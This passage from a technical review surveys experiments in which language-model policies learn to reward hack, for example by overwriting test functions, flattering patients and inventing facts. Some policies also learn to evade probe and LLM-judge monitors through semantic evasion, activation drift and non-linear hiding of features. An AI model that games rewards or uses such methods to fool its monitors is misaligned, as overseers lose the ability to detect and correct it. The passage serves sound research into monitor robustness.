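where the covariance is over the texts y′ that the policy writes. The inner product is positive when making y′ more probable would also raise the score on y. The penalty therefore lowers the score on y if this is more often true of high-scoring texts than of low-scoring ones. That seems likely, because the weights that make a model write cheating answers probably also strengthen the internal features by which a probe recognises cheating.

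Pure rotations contribute nothing to the inner product, as the review's argument requires. But most weights affect both the text and the activations, so drift can still occur when the activation term is left out, even though training no longer searches for it directly. Only experiments can show how large the remaining effect is.

### Three environments with loopholes

Wong and colleagues ran such experiments on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and had it answer without written reasoning. They built three environments in which the model learns to reward hack (earn reward through a flaw in the scoring) without prompting or fine-tuning to encourage it.

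In the coding environment, the model tries to solve 992 LeetCode problems. It earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, but its answer can replace the function that runs the tests. In the medical environment, agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis earns half as much as matching a physician's answer, which encourages sycophancy. In the third environment, the model writes short biographies, and the reward gives detail double weight, so the model can score higher by inventing facts. Training took 400 steps for coding and medicine and 200 for biographies. The researchers repeated each experiment with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data.

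Most of their work on activations used the coding environment. The probe was an attention probe based on Kramár and colleagues' designs, and it read layer 22 of 36. It was trained on general examples of deception, sycophancy and sandbagging, with no coding answers from the environment. The researchers had rejected simpler probes that averaged over tokens or read only the last one, because policies easily evaded them as answers grew longer. In the standard set-up, an answer lost 3 points if its probe score exceeded the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on the probe's validation data.

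Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems than the untrained one. This probe was not very accurate on the task, although the paper's abstract describes policies evading "highly accurate monitors". On labelled coding answers, the probe caught 51% of those that cheated and flagged 9.6% of the rest.

A rough calculation shows that the penalty was a weak deterrent. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points before any penalty. When cheating takes off, honest attempts succeed about 35% of the time, so they earn an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 points, which is 1.95 less than a successful cheat. On average, the penalty subtracts only 3 × (0.51 − 0.096) = 1.24 points more from cheating answers than from honest ones, so cheating would have earned more even if the policy had never learned to evade the probe.

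### Random errors and learnable errors

To separate accuracy from resistance to evasion, the researchers simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels, so the errors had no pattern that a policy could learn. If a simulated monitor is right with probability a, it penalises cheating answers by 3a on average and honest ones by 3(1 − a). The difference is 3(2a − 1), the same as for a perfect monitor with a smaller penalty. The random part of the error adds noise to the updates but, on average, contributes nothing to the text term.

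The difference is 2.4 points at 90% accuracy, 1.2 at 70% and zero at 50%. By this calculation, only the 90% monitor makes honesty score higher than cheating at a 35% success rate. Yet the 70% monitor suppressed cheating at least as well as the real probe, whose initial deterrent was almost the same at 1.24 points. The language model judge, Qwen3 235B, started with a much stronger deterrent of about 1.9 points but also did no better than the 70% monitor. This is good evidence that the policy could learn the judge's errors. The comparison is weaker evidence of this for the probe, which may simply have been too weak from the start.

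Policies that learned to evade the training judge also lowered the accuracy of judges that were not used in training. On the first three seeds, accuracy fell by 43% for the training judge and by 30% to 34% for three other language models. A second monitor that reads the same text may therefore share many of the first one's weaknesses.

### Evasion in the text, then in the activations

The first section split the score on a single text into the starting model's score, s₀, and the drift, s_θ − s₀. The same split works for a whole run. Let A be a reference set of cheating answers and B the set that the policy writes later in training. The change in the average score is

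mean_B(s_θ) − mean_A(s₀) = [mean_B(s₀) − mean_A(s₀)] + mean_B(s_θ − s₀),

where the bracket measures semantic evasion and the last term is the average drift. The starting model hardly ever cheats in the coding environment, so the reference set has to come from a run without a monitor.

Wong and colleagues measured semantic evasion by how well the probe performed on the starting model's activations, and drift as in the formula. In every run with a probe penalty, the policy first learned to cheat in ways that the original probe missed, and drift appeared only after cheating had become dominant. Drift therefore can't explain how the cheating began. Testing only the finished model would have shown both kinds of evasion but not the order in which they appeared.

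The researchers then built a second, in-domain probe from the outputs of three coding runs without a monitor. Its AUROC was 0.983, compared with 0.84 for the general probe. They used it to penalise new runs with the same three seeds and the same order of training problems, as well as runs with seven other seeds. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and negative drift means a lower score on the policy's own activations.

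| Runs with a probe penalty | Mean drift | 95% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| General probe | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 | Most runs cheated |
| In-domain probe, same three seeds | 0.0 | −0.01 to 0.01 | No run cheated |
| In-domain probe, seven new seeds | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 | Cheating suppressed |
| Runs that collapsed into useless answers | −0.62 | −0.80 to −0.45 | Almost nothing solved |

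Wong and colleagues conclude that a probe has to match a particular run very closely to prevent drift entirely. Three repeated seeds are limited evidence for this. To build such a probe for a large training run, a developer would first have to complete the run without protection. The first and third rows may also not be fully comparable because, according to an appendix, the in-domain runs used an easier set of problems, some of which overlapped with the probe's training data.

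The researchers trained general probes at five layers but penalised the policy with only one, and the resulting drift was mostly local. It was strong at layer 22, with some at layer 18 and none at layer 9, while scores at layers 27 and 35 rose slightly. A rotation shared by the whole model would normally affect every layer, so the policy had probably changed in some other way. The result also counts against the commenter's guess that evasion learned through reinforcement would spread widely to other probes. Developers could keep probes at distant layers out of training and use them as a check, although these five shared their training data and may share other weaknesses.

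Wong and colleagues say their result contradicts that of Taufeeque and colleagues, who did not find that an ordinary reward penalty encourages drift. It also differs from *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a preliminary benchmark that the same team published in 2025 on an earlier version of the coding environment. In that benchmark, a probe penalty eliminated reward hacking in every run and did better than a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, although a minority of runs showed signs of evasion. The outcome evidently depends a good deal on the details of the probe and the environment.

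### A probe that failed without any cheating

In one run with a lower alarm threshold, the policy never learned to cheat, so the run looked like a complete success. At the start, the probe flagged about 60% of the policy's answers, all false alarms. By step 400, the probe flagged almost none, and average drift had reached −0.2.

The researchers then tested the same probe on the trained model's activations for a stored set of answers that included cheating. The probe caught 48% of the cheating answers, down from 89% before training. If the policy had begun to cheat later, the probe would have missed about half of the cheating, and the developer would have had no warning from the policy's recent answers.

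The covariance formula explains how this can happen in an honest policy. The penalty creates pressure wherever scores differ between answers, even if none are dishonest. In this run, the drift made the probe more accurate on the training answers by removing false alarms, but worse at recognising the behaviour it was meant to catch. A high false-positive rate is therefore more harmful in a reward than in a monitor, where it mainly wastes reviewers' time.

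This was a single run, but the in-domain probe also drifted on new seeds without a breakout of cheating. Wong and colleagues recommend tracking drift throughout training, whatever the outputs look like. Running the starting model on an occasional sample of texts would be enough, and would take much less compute than using a frozen copy for every reward. Testing the probe on a stored set of known cheating answers also measures its recall directly.

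### How much weight to give the probe

A stronger penalty deters cheating but also increases the reward for evasion. To measure this trade-off, the researchers defined monitor reward dominance as the average of

|monitor penalty| / (|format reward| + |correctness reward|)

over the first 20 training steps, before cheating emerges. They varied it by changing the penalty's weight, the alarm threshold and the way the score entered training.

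Higher dominance went with less reward hacking (r = −0.65) and with more negative drift (r = −0.24). A linear fit on dominance explains about 42% of the variation in hacking and 6% of the variation in drift. Dominance is therefore fairly useful for judging whether a penalty is strong enough to deter hacking, but a poor guide to how much a particular run will drift. Light or infrequent penalties did not stop the hacking, and the policy learned to hack the reward without first learning to evade the probe.

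At the other extreme, some runs stopped solving problems altogether, including 40% of those with a penalty proportional to the probe's score and twice the usual weight. At that setting, the average penalty was close to the full reward for a correct solution. When a group contained only wrong answers and most were penalised, a useless answer with a low probe score earned more reward than the others, so training reinforced it. Wong and colleagues count such runs as reward hacking, because the policy had learned to avoid the monitor's penalty instead of doing the task. Across the study, only 12 of 670 runs collapsed, two of them for reasons unrelated to a monitor.

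### Dropping flagged answers

Developers can leave flagged answers out of the policy-gradient update instead of penalising them, a method Wong and colleagues call screening. Screening with probes eliminated drift, but some policies still learned to cheat through semantic evasion. Screening brought no benefit with language-model judges.

Penalising flagged answers directly rewards the policy for lowering its probe score. Screening them out removes that reward, but the policy can still exploit the probe's existing mistakes. Suppose a group contains 16 cheating answers, each worth 3.5 points, and the probe flags eight of them. With a 3-point penalty, the flagged answers earn 0.5 and the others 3.5, so GRPO gives them weights of −1 and +1 respectively and directly reinforces lower probe scores. With screening, the eight remaining answers have equal rewards, so the policy-gradient update is zero.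 But if the group also contains failed honest attempts, the cheating answers that the probe missed will earn more than these and become more common.

In these runs, some policies learned to cheat under screening but showed no drift, so learning to cheat probably does not fully explain the drift under penalties.

Screening gives the policy no signal that the flagged behaviour is bad, which can be a problem even with perfect labels. When the researchers screened with the true labels, cheating still emerged in four of ten runs. The labels covered only answers that replaced the tests and failed to solve the problem. Answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in training, as did unsuccessful attempts to cheat, and cheating spread through these answers. A screening rule therefore has to cover the behaviour that leads to cheating as well as cheating itself. Wong and colleagues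 lower the alarm threshold to deal with this, but that also discards more honest answers.

Developers can also make honest work more rewarding. Nanda argues that if the policy has a good alternative, an intervention only has to be harder to get around than the desired behaviour is to learn. The experiments with easier coding problems fit this view. Without a monitor, all runs ended in reward hacking on the standard problems, where the untrained model's success rate was 20%, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set, where it was 49%. Cheating also began about 70 steps later on average on the easier set. Doubling the length of training on that set made almost no difference, so a lack of training time doesn't explain why some policies stayed honest.

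In the medical environment, a lower threshold, screening and easier questions together cut sycophancy by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, while performance fell by only 1.2 points. The original probe penalty had not reduced sycophancy. The improved set-up used a crude probe, with an AUROC of 0.65, which flagged 75% of sycophantic answers and 48% of the others, but the policy apparently still had enough good answers to learn from. Choosing the threshold required labelled examples from the environment, which developers may not have for a behaviour they haven't seen.

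The same approach reduced invented facts in the biographies by only 9 points, while the best language-model judge reduced them by 86.2 points. Screening and easier prompts made the probe's result slightly worse. The probe had detected 68% of the bad biographies in a labelled set, but it detected only about 30% of those the policy produced during training. Screening could not correct for this because it removes only the answers the probe flags.

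## Training with gradients through the probe

When the loss includes the probe's score, its gradient gives a direction in which to move every activation while the text stays the same. This is the activation term from the previous section, which ordinary policy-gradient training omits. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses only this term. At each step, the model writes answers to eight harmful and eight benign prompts, and the update changes the weights so that the probe gives those same answers lower scores. The loss does not directly make low-scoring answers more probable, but behaviour can still change because later layers use the altered activations to choose the next token.

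### One direction for every token

For a linear probe, the loss described in the first section pushes the activations of every token that scores above −1 in the same direction, −w, whether the token belongs to a harmful answer or a benign one. It does not push the other tokens' activations. A simple way to satisfy the loss is a translation, which adds the same vector c to all activations and so changes every score by w · c.

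In the two-dimensional example from the first section, w = (3, 4) and b = −5. A harmful answer with activation (3, 2) scores 12, and a benign one with activation (1, 0.25) scores −1. Adding (−1.56, −2.08) to both activations lowers the scores to −1 and −14. The loss is then zero, but the gap between the scores is still 13, and lowering the threshold by 13 would restore all the old decisions. Later layers can compensate for a constant offset, so the model may keep writing the same harmful answers.

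Refitting the probe after every update removes the benefit of translating or rotating the activations, because the new b compensates for a translation and the new w for a rotation. Two lasting ways to lower the loss remain. The model can write answers that no longer resemble harmful ones, which is what the developer wants, or its activations can change until no linear probe separates harmful from benign text well.

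### Frozen, updated and retrained probes

The ETH Zurich and Tübingen study compares a frozen probe with two kinds of refitted probe. After each model update, a continuously updated probe trains for more steps from its current weights (2,000 steps for a linear probe), while a retrained probe starts from scratch. Both always use the same labelled texts, with activations taken from the current model. Refitting can therefore adapt a probe to changes in the model's representations without new labels, but it can't adapt the probe to kinds of harmful text missing from the labelled data.

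The researchers used Mistral 7B, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals they had removed. They trained LoRA adapters (small add-on matrices) for up to 50 steps. They tried a single linear probe and a set of 16 non-linear probes that flags a token if any of them does. In the table, harmfulness is an automated rating from 0 to 1 of the answers to 40 harmful prompts. The AUROC is for a new linear probe, fitted after training at whichever layer gave the best result.

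| Model | Probe during training | Harmfulness: linear probe | Harmfulness: 16 non-linear probes | New probe's AUROC: linear | New probe's AUROC: 16 non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None (before training) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Mistral | Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Mistral | Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Mistral | Retrained | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
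| Llama | None (before training) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Llama | Frozen | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Llama | Continuously updated | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Llama | Retrained | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

When the probe was frozen, the probe loss fell to zero but the models stayed harmful. Refitting the probe in either way worked far better. The table isn't enough to tell which way is better, because ratings elsewhere in the paper for the same checkpoints on the same prompts differ by up to 0.16.

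The frozen probe failed as the gradient suggests. Its average scores on harmful and benign answers fell together until the harmful ones crossed the fixed boundary. A plot of the first five steps shows the activations of both classes moving together along −w but remaining separate, and a new probe could still separate them at the end.

The updated and retrained probes rotated by up to about 90° from their starting direction. This angle probably overstates how much the model changed, because many directions can separate the same two classes almost equally well. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained several probes on different samples from one unchanged model and found that their directions had low cosine similarity (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). To attribute a rotation to training, one would have to compare it with the angle between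 two probes trained on the same unchanged model.

### What the models did instead

The models in the ETH Zurich and Tübingen study became less harmful without learning to refuse. At the selected checkpoints with continuously updated probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts. Some answers reinterpreted the request, such as one that treated a "bomb" as a dish and gave its recipe. Others looked compliant but contained nothing usable, and a large share, particularly from Mistral, were broken or repetitive text. The loss only penalises activations on the wrong side of a boundary, so the model never gets an example of a good answer from it.

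The damage was mostly confined to harmful prompts. The researchers selected checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original performance on three standard benchmarks, and these refused no more than 6% of 250 safe prompts. However, the change was easy to undo. Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the harmfulness of one Llama model trained with updated probes from 0.09 to 0.83, while that of the ordinary safety-trained Llama rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. Further training may override a small adapter, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

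The recipe also shows a limit of the AUROC results. A new probe gave the recipe a low average score, although "bomb" still scored highest of its words. The AUROCs were measured on fixed collections of texts, so they are good evidence that the trained model still represents harmful subject matter when it reads about it. They are weaker evidence of how well a new probe would monitor the trained model's own answers, which differ from those texts.

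To make Qwen3-14B more honest, the researchers trained it with continuously updated probes at 16 layers. On 100 prompts that pressured the model to contradict its own beliefs, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes. These scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the best checkpoint. The answers remained coherent, and many challenged a false premise. New probes separated honest from dishonest text almost perfectly on held-out examples from the dataset used to fit them. But on the pressure prompts, their AUROC was only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards, so monitoring on those prompts was poor even before training.

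### Three ways to score the same puzzle

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a frozen scorer, a live-probe reward and gradients through the probe on the same task. The work comes from Goodfire, which also produced the study of factual claims in an earlier section. The policy, Qwen3.5-9B, had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target. A second file contained the exact value, but the model was told not to open it. A correct solution on the n-th attempt earned 0.8 + 0.2/n points, whether or not the model had opened the file. The puzzle also had an easy honest solution, because the target was always the lowest number in the range.

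The researchers ran each method with three seeds, training for 150 updates of 512 attempts each. They took the highest score over the tokens of each attempt, compared it with the scores of the other attempts in the group, and subtracted 0.4 points per standard deviation. The frozen scorer was Qwen3.6-35B, which is larger than the policy. It gives the same guarantee as a frozen copy, but any difference in its results could also reflect its size.

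Ordinary training raised the share of attempts that peeked from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. All three uses of the score nearly eliminated peeking, and the resulting policies solved 96% to 98% of puzzles honestly. These gains carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file, a task the policies had never trained on. On that task, the policies trained with their own activations solved 48% to 60% of puzzles honestly, and those trained with the frozen scorer solved 71% honestly.

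The methods differed much more in their effect on the original probe. The researchers ran each trained policy on the same set of attempts by the starting model and tested the probe on the resulting activations. Training with gradients through the probe lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.98 to 0.57, close to chance. The other methods lowered it to between 0.87 and 0.90. A refitted probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case.

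The refitted probe's direction also moved furthest when the policy was trained with gradients through the probe. At update 150, its cosine with the original direction was 0.53 (an angle of about 58°), compared with 0.65 to 0.75 (about 49° to 41°) for the other policies. Much of the rotation therefore happened without any gradient through the probe. The frozen scorer cannot reward drift, so the rotation under it must come from ordinary learning or from variation between probe fits.

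Average activations moved less, with cosines of 0.91 to 0.97 for all policies.

### Translation and restructuring

Fel and colleagues also reran the harmfulness experiment, with one seed per setting. They compared putting the updated probe in the loss with using two rewards based on the difference between average activations on harmful and safe answers. One reward used the policy's own activations, and the other used those of a frozen copy of the starting model. They did not use the safe or harmful prompts in this table to choose checkpoints.

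| Model | Training signal | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None (before training) | 0.73 | 91% | 0.87 |
| Mistral | Gradient through an updated probe | 0.21 | 91% | 0.64 |
| Mistral | Reward from the policy's activations | 0.01 | 72% | 0.84 |
| Mistral | Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 67% | 0.84 |
| Llama | None (before training) | 0.72 | 89% | 0.87 |
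| Llama | Gradient through an updated probe | 0.30 | 86% | 0.52 |
| Llama | Reward from the policy's activations | 0.02 | 73% | 0.85 |
| Llama | Reward from a frozen copy | 0.03 | 81% | 0.85 |

The rewards reduced harmfulness more than the gradient method did but left more safe prompts unanswered. This part of the comparison favours the researchers' own method, because they also tuned the number of samples and how they assigned credit to tokens. The gradient method used a different direction from the rewards. But when the researchers used the gradient method's probe as a plain reward, the original probe's AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86.

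In a further control to isolate the gradient's effect, the researchers began with a loss that used a frozen copy's scores and reached the policy only through its token probabilities. They then added the initial probe's loss on the policy's own activations, which lowered that probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74.

Translation alone can't explain these falls, because adding w · c to every score leaves the ranking of the texts unchanged, and AUROC depends only on the ranking. Even with a frozen probe in the loss, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to around 0.6 within 50 updates. The common shift in the ETH Zurich and Tübingen plot was therefore probably only the first part of the change. The form of the loss may explain the rest, because tokens with high scores have further to move before they reach −1, so the gap between the classes can shrink. Fel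 and colleagues also trained only on harmful prompts, which may have pushed harmful text further than benign text.

After 400 updates to Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it ranked harmful answers below safe ones more often than not. Refitted linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers. A small neural network scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher, about the same gain as in a control without a harmfulness penalty. The model had changed how it represented harmfulness, but a new linear probe could still recover the information almost as easily.

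The probe in the loss read layer 19, but the original probes also lost accuracy at other layers, from about layer 6 onwards, because the gradient passes through all the earlier layers. Wong and colleagues found that drift was mostly local when training with an ordinary reward, so checking with probes at distant layers may help with a reward but is much less useful with a gradient.

Training rotated the direction between average harmful and safe activations, but the size of the rotation was a poor guide to whether the original probe still worked. The rotation reached 62° with the gradient method. It was also about 50° on Mistral with the frozen-copy reward, yet the original probe there still had an AUROC of 0.84. A probe can still work after the averages move if its own direction picks up enough of the difference between harmful and safe activations.

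With longer training, the loss could also fall because some tokens no longer counted towards it. The researchers had excluded tokens with unusually long activation vectors from all training terms. Training through the probe made activations longer until some tokens were excluded and the probe loss no longer affected them.

### Why drift under a plain reward differs between studies

In the puzzle, a live-probe reward damaged the original probe no more than a frozen scorer did. But Wong and colleagues found average drift of −0.24 with a general probe and −0.32 with an in-domain probe on new seeds. Several differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy.

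The results conflict partly because drift was measured differently. Wong and colleagues measured how far the average score fell on the policy's own texts, whereas Fel and colleagues used AUROC on fixed texts in the harmfulness experiment. If every score fell by the same amount, the average would fall by that amount but AUROC would not change. Such a shift would also fit the run in which Wong and colleagues' policy never cheated but the probe stopped raising false alarms and lost nearly half its recall. But a shift should also lower the balanced accuracy of an unchanged probe, and in the puzzle this fell no further with the live-probe reward than with the frozen scorer, so the puzzle result needs another explanation.

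Training length is a possible explanation, because the runs differed in how many times they updated the weights. The puzzle runs made 150 updates and the harmfulness comparison made only 50, compared with 400 in Wong and colleagues' coding runs. The number of texts differed less, with 76,800 attempts in the puzzle runs and 102,400 answers in the coding runs. Fel and colleagues extended some runs to 400 or 1,000 updates, and the original probe still scored 0.85 to 0.86, but those runs used a frozen copy of the probe, which does not reward drift.

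Relative to the reward at stake, the puzzle's penalty started out at least as strong as the one in Wong and colleagues' coding environment. If a share p of a group peeks and the probe separates those attempts perfectly, the scores of peeking and honest attempts differ by 1/√(p(1 − p)) standard deviations. With p = 0.15 this is 2.8, which makes the penalty for peeking about 1.1 points larger than for an honest attempt, more than the full reward for a solution. In the coding environment, the general probe took away only 1.24 of the 1.95 points that a successful cheat gained over an honest attempt.

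Unlike Wong and colleagues' penalty, which stayed at 3 points for any flagged answer, the puzzle's penalty faded. The researchers scaled it down as rewards within a group became more equal, reaching zero when the rewards were identical. Since the honest solution was easy, most attempts soon earned nearly full marks, which left little pressure on the scores.

Making honest success easy doesn't prevent drift on its own, because their in-domain probe drifted on new seeds even though it suppressed cheating and the problems were easier. A fading penalty combined with an easy task fits both results best, but neither study tested this. A useful experiment would run the puzzle for 400 updates with a penalty that does not fade, and measure the average score and the AUROC on a stored set of texts.

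### Preference training, held-out probes and ensembles

Wehner and Fritz compared training with a gradient through the probe to training that uses a probe without a gradient. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, respond to toxic online comments. In the version without a gradient, the model wrote five replies to each comment, and a probe picked the least and most toxic. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, then made the least toxic reply more probable relative to the most toxic. For comparison, they also had a text classifier pick the pairs instead of the probe. Before training, 23% of replies to the test comments were toxic.

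| Chooser of the pairs | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes, averaged | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The held-out probes were trained before DPO, on separate data, and were not used in it. Wehner and Fritz expected training with probes to harm the held-out probes most, but training with the classifier did. They suggest that preference training with a probe gives the model an incentive to keep the features that the probe uses. This is doubtful, because the probe's scores are used only to choose the preference pairs, so neither method rewards any particular activations.

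Chance is a more likely explanation, because each result comes from one seed and the toxicity rates come from 100 replies, so the classifier and the ten probes differ by four replies. A less toxic model also produces fewer examples for fitting a new probe. In the harmfulness experiment, Fel and colleagues ran DPO on larger models with pairs that a text-based judge chose, and the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.86 to 0.87.

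In the version that used the probe's gradient, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned Gemma on 10,000 toxic comments and added a frozen probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%. With the probe, it still rose to 35%, whether they used one probe or cycled through ten. The language-modelling loss directly rewarded toxic text, which may have outweighed the probe's penalty.

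The probes used in the loss became slightly less accurate, with AUROCs of 0.942 to 0.958 compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning. Retrained probes reached 0.957 to 0.973, about the same as without a probe in the loss. The damage was far milder than in the harmfulness experiments, but the training also achieved much less. An ensemble appeared to help with preference training but made little difference here. Wehner and Fritz conclude that developers rarely need an ensemble if they can retrain the probe afterwards.

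### Does refitting train against readability?

Training against a frozen probe can easily move the same information to a direction that the probe doesn't read. Refitting the probe lets it read the new direction. The objection to repeated refitting is that it amounts to training against every linear probe, so harmful information may end up in a form that none of them can read.

Fel and colleagues produced this outcome in a small network whose task depended on several ordinary features and one unwanted feature. During training, they repeatedly found the direction that carried the unwanted feature and removed it from the activations. When they refitted the direction every 20 or more steps, the network kept rebuilding the feature in a form that a linear probe could read. When they refitted it every ten steps or fewer, a linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the feature's variance, while a non-linear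 one explained 99%. The network was still using the feature, because its accuracy just after a fresh removal was 0.80, well above the 0.652 possible without it. In a separate set of five runs, the non-linear form also took over with refits every 20 steps, so there is no fixed safe interval.

A simplified example shows how a network can keep information that a linear probe can't detect. Let u be the unwanted feature and c an ordinary one, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of the other. If the network stores the product p = uc, then p averages zero whether u is +1 or −1, and no weighted sum of p and c is correlated with u. But a later non-linear layer can recover u by computing pc = uc² = u. When the researchers removed the non-linear layer above the intervention, the network could no longer use the hidden feature and its accuracy fell to chance.

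The researchers saw a similar result in DINOv2, a much larger image model, when they erased the linear trace of a picture's background at one layer during training. A refitted linear probe at that layer had an AUROC of 0.59, while a non-linear probe exceeded 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again.

The language-model experiments have not shown this so far. In the ETH Zurich and Tübingen study, new linear probes at the best layer did almost as well after training with refits as after training with a frozen probe, with AUROC differing by at most 0.01. However, the paper reports that some later layers became harder to monitor when the researchers retrained the probe from scratch at every step. Fel and colleagues' 400-update run is stronger evidence against the objection, because linear probes still worked across the layers and non-linear ones added little, but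 it is only one run on one model.

These experiments also probably put less pressure on the model to hide information from the probe than the small-network experiment did. The small network needed the unwanted feature to do its task, and the intervention removed the feature's linear trace completely. The harmfulness training penalised only the model's own answers, so the model could avoid the penalty by writing something else. A large reward for the unwanted behaviour, as in the coding environment, would increase the pressure to keep the information in a form the probe cannot read. None of these studies combined such a reward with a probe that the researchers kept refitting and differentiating through.

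## How far each adversary can move the probe's reading

The experiments so far used different models, probes and measures of success, so we can't use their results to rank the adversaries. Comparing the set of activations each adversary can produce is more direct, because activations are the probe's only input.

### The activations each adversary can produce

Suppose an attacker controls *a* positions in a model's input. If the vocabulary has *V* tokens, an attacker who can only enter text has *V^a* options, each of which puts stored embeddings at those positions. An attacker who sets the vectors directly has all of these options and many more, so the best embedding attack is at least as strong as the best token attack at the same positions. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) makes the same point about prompts that adapt a model to a task, and adds that inserting vectors at every layer gives even more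 freedom.

This ordering holds only if both attacks target the same model and count success in the same way, and if the embedding attacker can make changes large enough to reproduce token swaps. If a test limits embedding changes to a small distance ε and no other token's embedding is within ε of the original, the embedding attacker can't reproduce any swap, and a token attack could do better.

If the reward comes from a probe on a frozen copy of the model, the policy can only produce activations that some text produces in that copy. The policy writes the answer, while an outsider writes the user's message, so each has options the other lacks. An embedding attack on the user's message therefore doesn't limit how far the policy could move the probe's reading. To include everything the policy could write, the attack would have to change the embeddings at every position in the answer.

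A policy scored on its own activations can also change which activation a text produces. One way is the rotation described earlier, for which *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) gives a step-by-step proof. A rotation can point an activation h in any direction without changing the model's output, so the score can take any value between b − ||w|| ||h|| and b + ||w|| ||h||. In the first section's example, with w = (3, 4), b = −5 and h = (3, 2), the range is −23.0 to 13.0.

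Policy training can move the reading beyond even that range, because RMSNorm divides out the activation's length, except for the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying everything the model writes to its activations by 10 therefore multiplies w · h by 10 but leaves the output essentially unchanged. An attack on the starting model tests a fixed map from texts to activations, so it can't bound the reading once training can change that map.

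Such a policy also keeps, at least approximately, the options it would have under a frozen-copy reward. If training changes only the layers above the probe, the policy writes different texts, but any given text still produces the same activation at the probe's layer.

Training may not find these changes, because they have to match across the whole model. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) claims that models trained from different random seeds compute the same function up to a rotation of their activations, and that the same is true of checkpoints from a single run. If so, ordinary training already rotates the activations somewhat, but the evidence comes from models with at most 70 million parameters.

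Text prompts can produce only countably many activations, while the space of possible activations is continuous. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, used this to prove that steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, almost surely produces activations that no prompt can produce. Someone could choose the vector to match a prompt's activations at one token, but the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

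The theorem has limited relevance to probes because it concerns exact matches. It would apply even to a shift of one billionth, which would not noticeably change any probe's reading. To evade a probe, an attacker only needs text that still makes the same request and whose activation falls on the harmless side of the threshold. Mishra and colleagues leave near misses to future work, and their proof does not cover quantised models, which round their numbers coarsely.

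### First-order reach

For small changes, derivatives show how far each adversary can move the score. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the activation h with respect to the embedding e at one position. Changing e by δ changes the score by approximately

w · Jδ = (Jᵀw) · δ.

By the inequality that gave the margin, a change no longer than ε can lower the score by at most ε||Jᵀw||. A token attacker has to choose δ from a list, so the best single swap is the one with the lowest value of

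(Jᵀw) · (e′ − e)

over all the tokens e′ in the vocabulary and all the positions the attacker controls, with J taken at each position. For a weight update Δθ on a fixed text, the score changes by approximately

w · (∂h/∂θ)Δθ.

If the probe reads a frozen copy, this last change is zero.

An invented model with one token and one layer lets us compare the three adversaries. It computes h = We, where the matrix W has rows (3, 0) and (−1, 3). The embedding e = (1, 1) gives the activation (3, 2) from earlier, which scores 12 against a threshold of 2. J equals W, so Jᵀw = (5, 12), which has length 13. The vocabulary has three other tokens. Two of them, with embeddings (0, 1) and (2, 0.5), preserve the request and score 7 and 11. The third, with embedding (1, 0), scores 0 but changes the request.

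| Change, of length 1 in each case | New score |
|---|---|
| Best change to the embedding | −1 |
| Best token swap that keeps the request, to (0, 1) | 7 |
| Best change to the weights | 4.9 |
| Lowering only the top-left weight | 9 |

The embedding attacker gets the probe's reading below the threshold and the text-only attacker does not, although both move the embedding the same distance. With a budget of only ε = 0.3, however, the embedding attacker can lower the reading only to 8.1, which is higher than the text-only attacker reaches by swapping a token. A small budget can therefore reverse the usual ordering, in which the embedding attacker lowers the reading further.

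A weight change of unit length can move the score by at most ||w|| ||e||, or about 7.1. (Units of weight and embedding are not comparable, so the third row does not show that weight changes are weaker.) Training with a gradient through the probe moves the weights in exactly the direction that achieves this maximum. The table's last row represents an update that training on a plain reward produces because of its effect on the text. It also lowers the score, but by less than half as much. Weight changes affect other texts too. For example, the unit-length change that most lowers the score of (1, 1) also lowers the score of (0, 1) from 7 to about 3.5.

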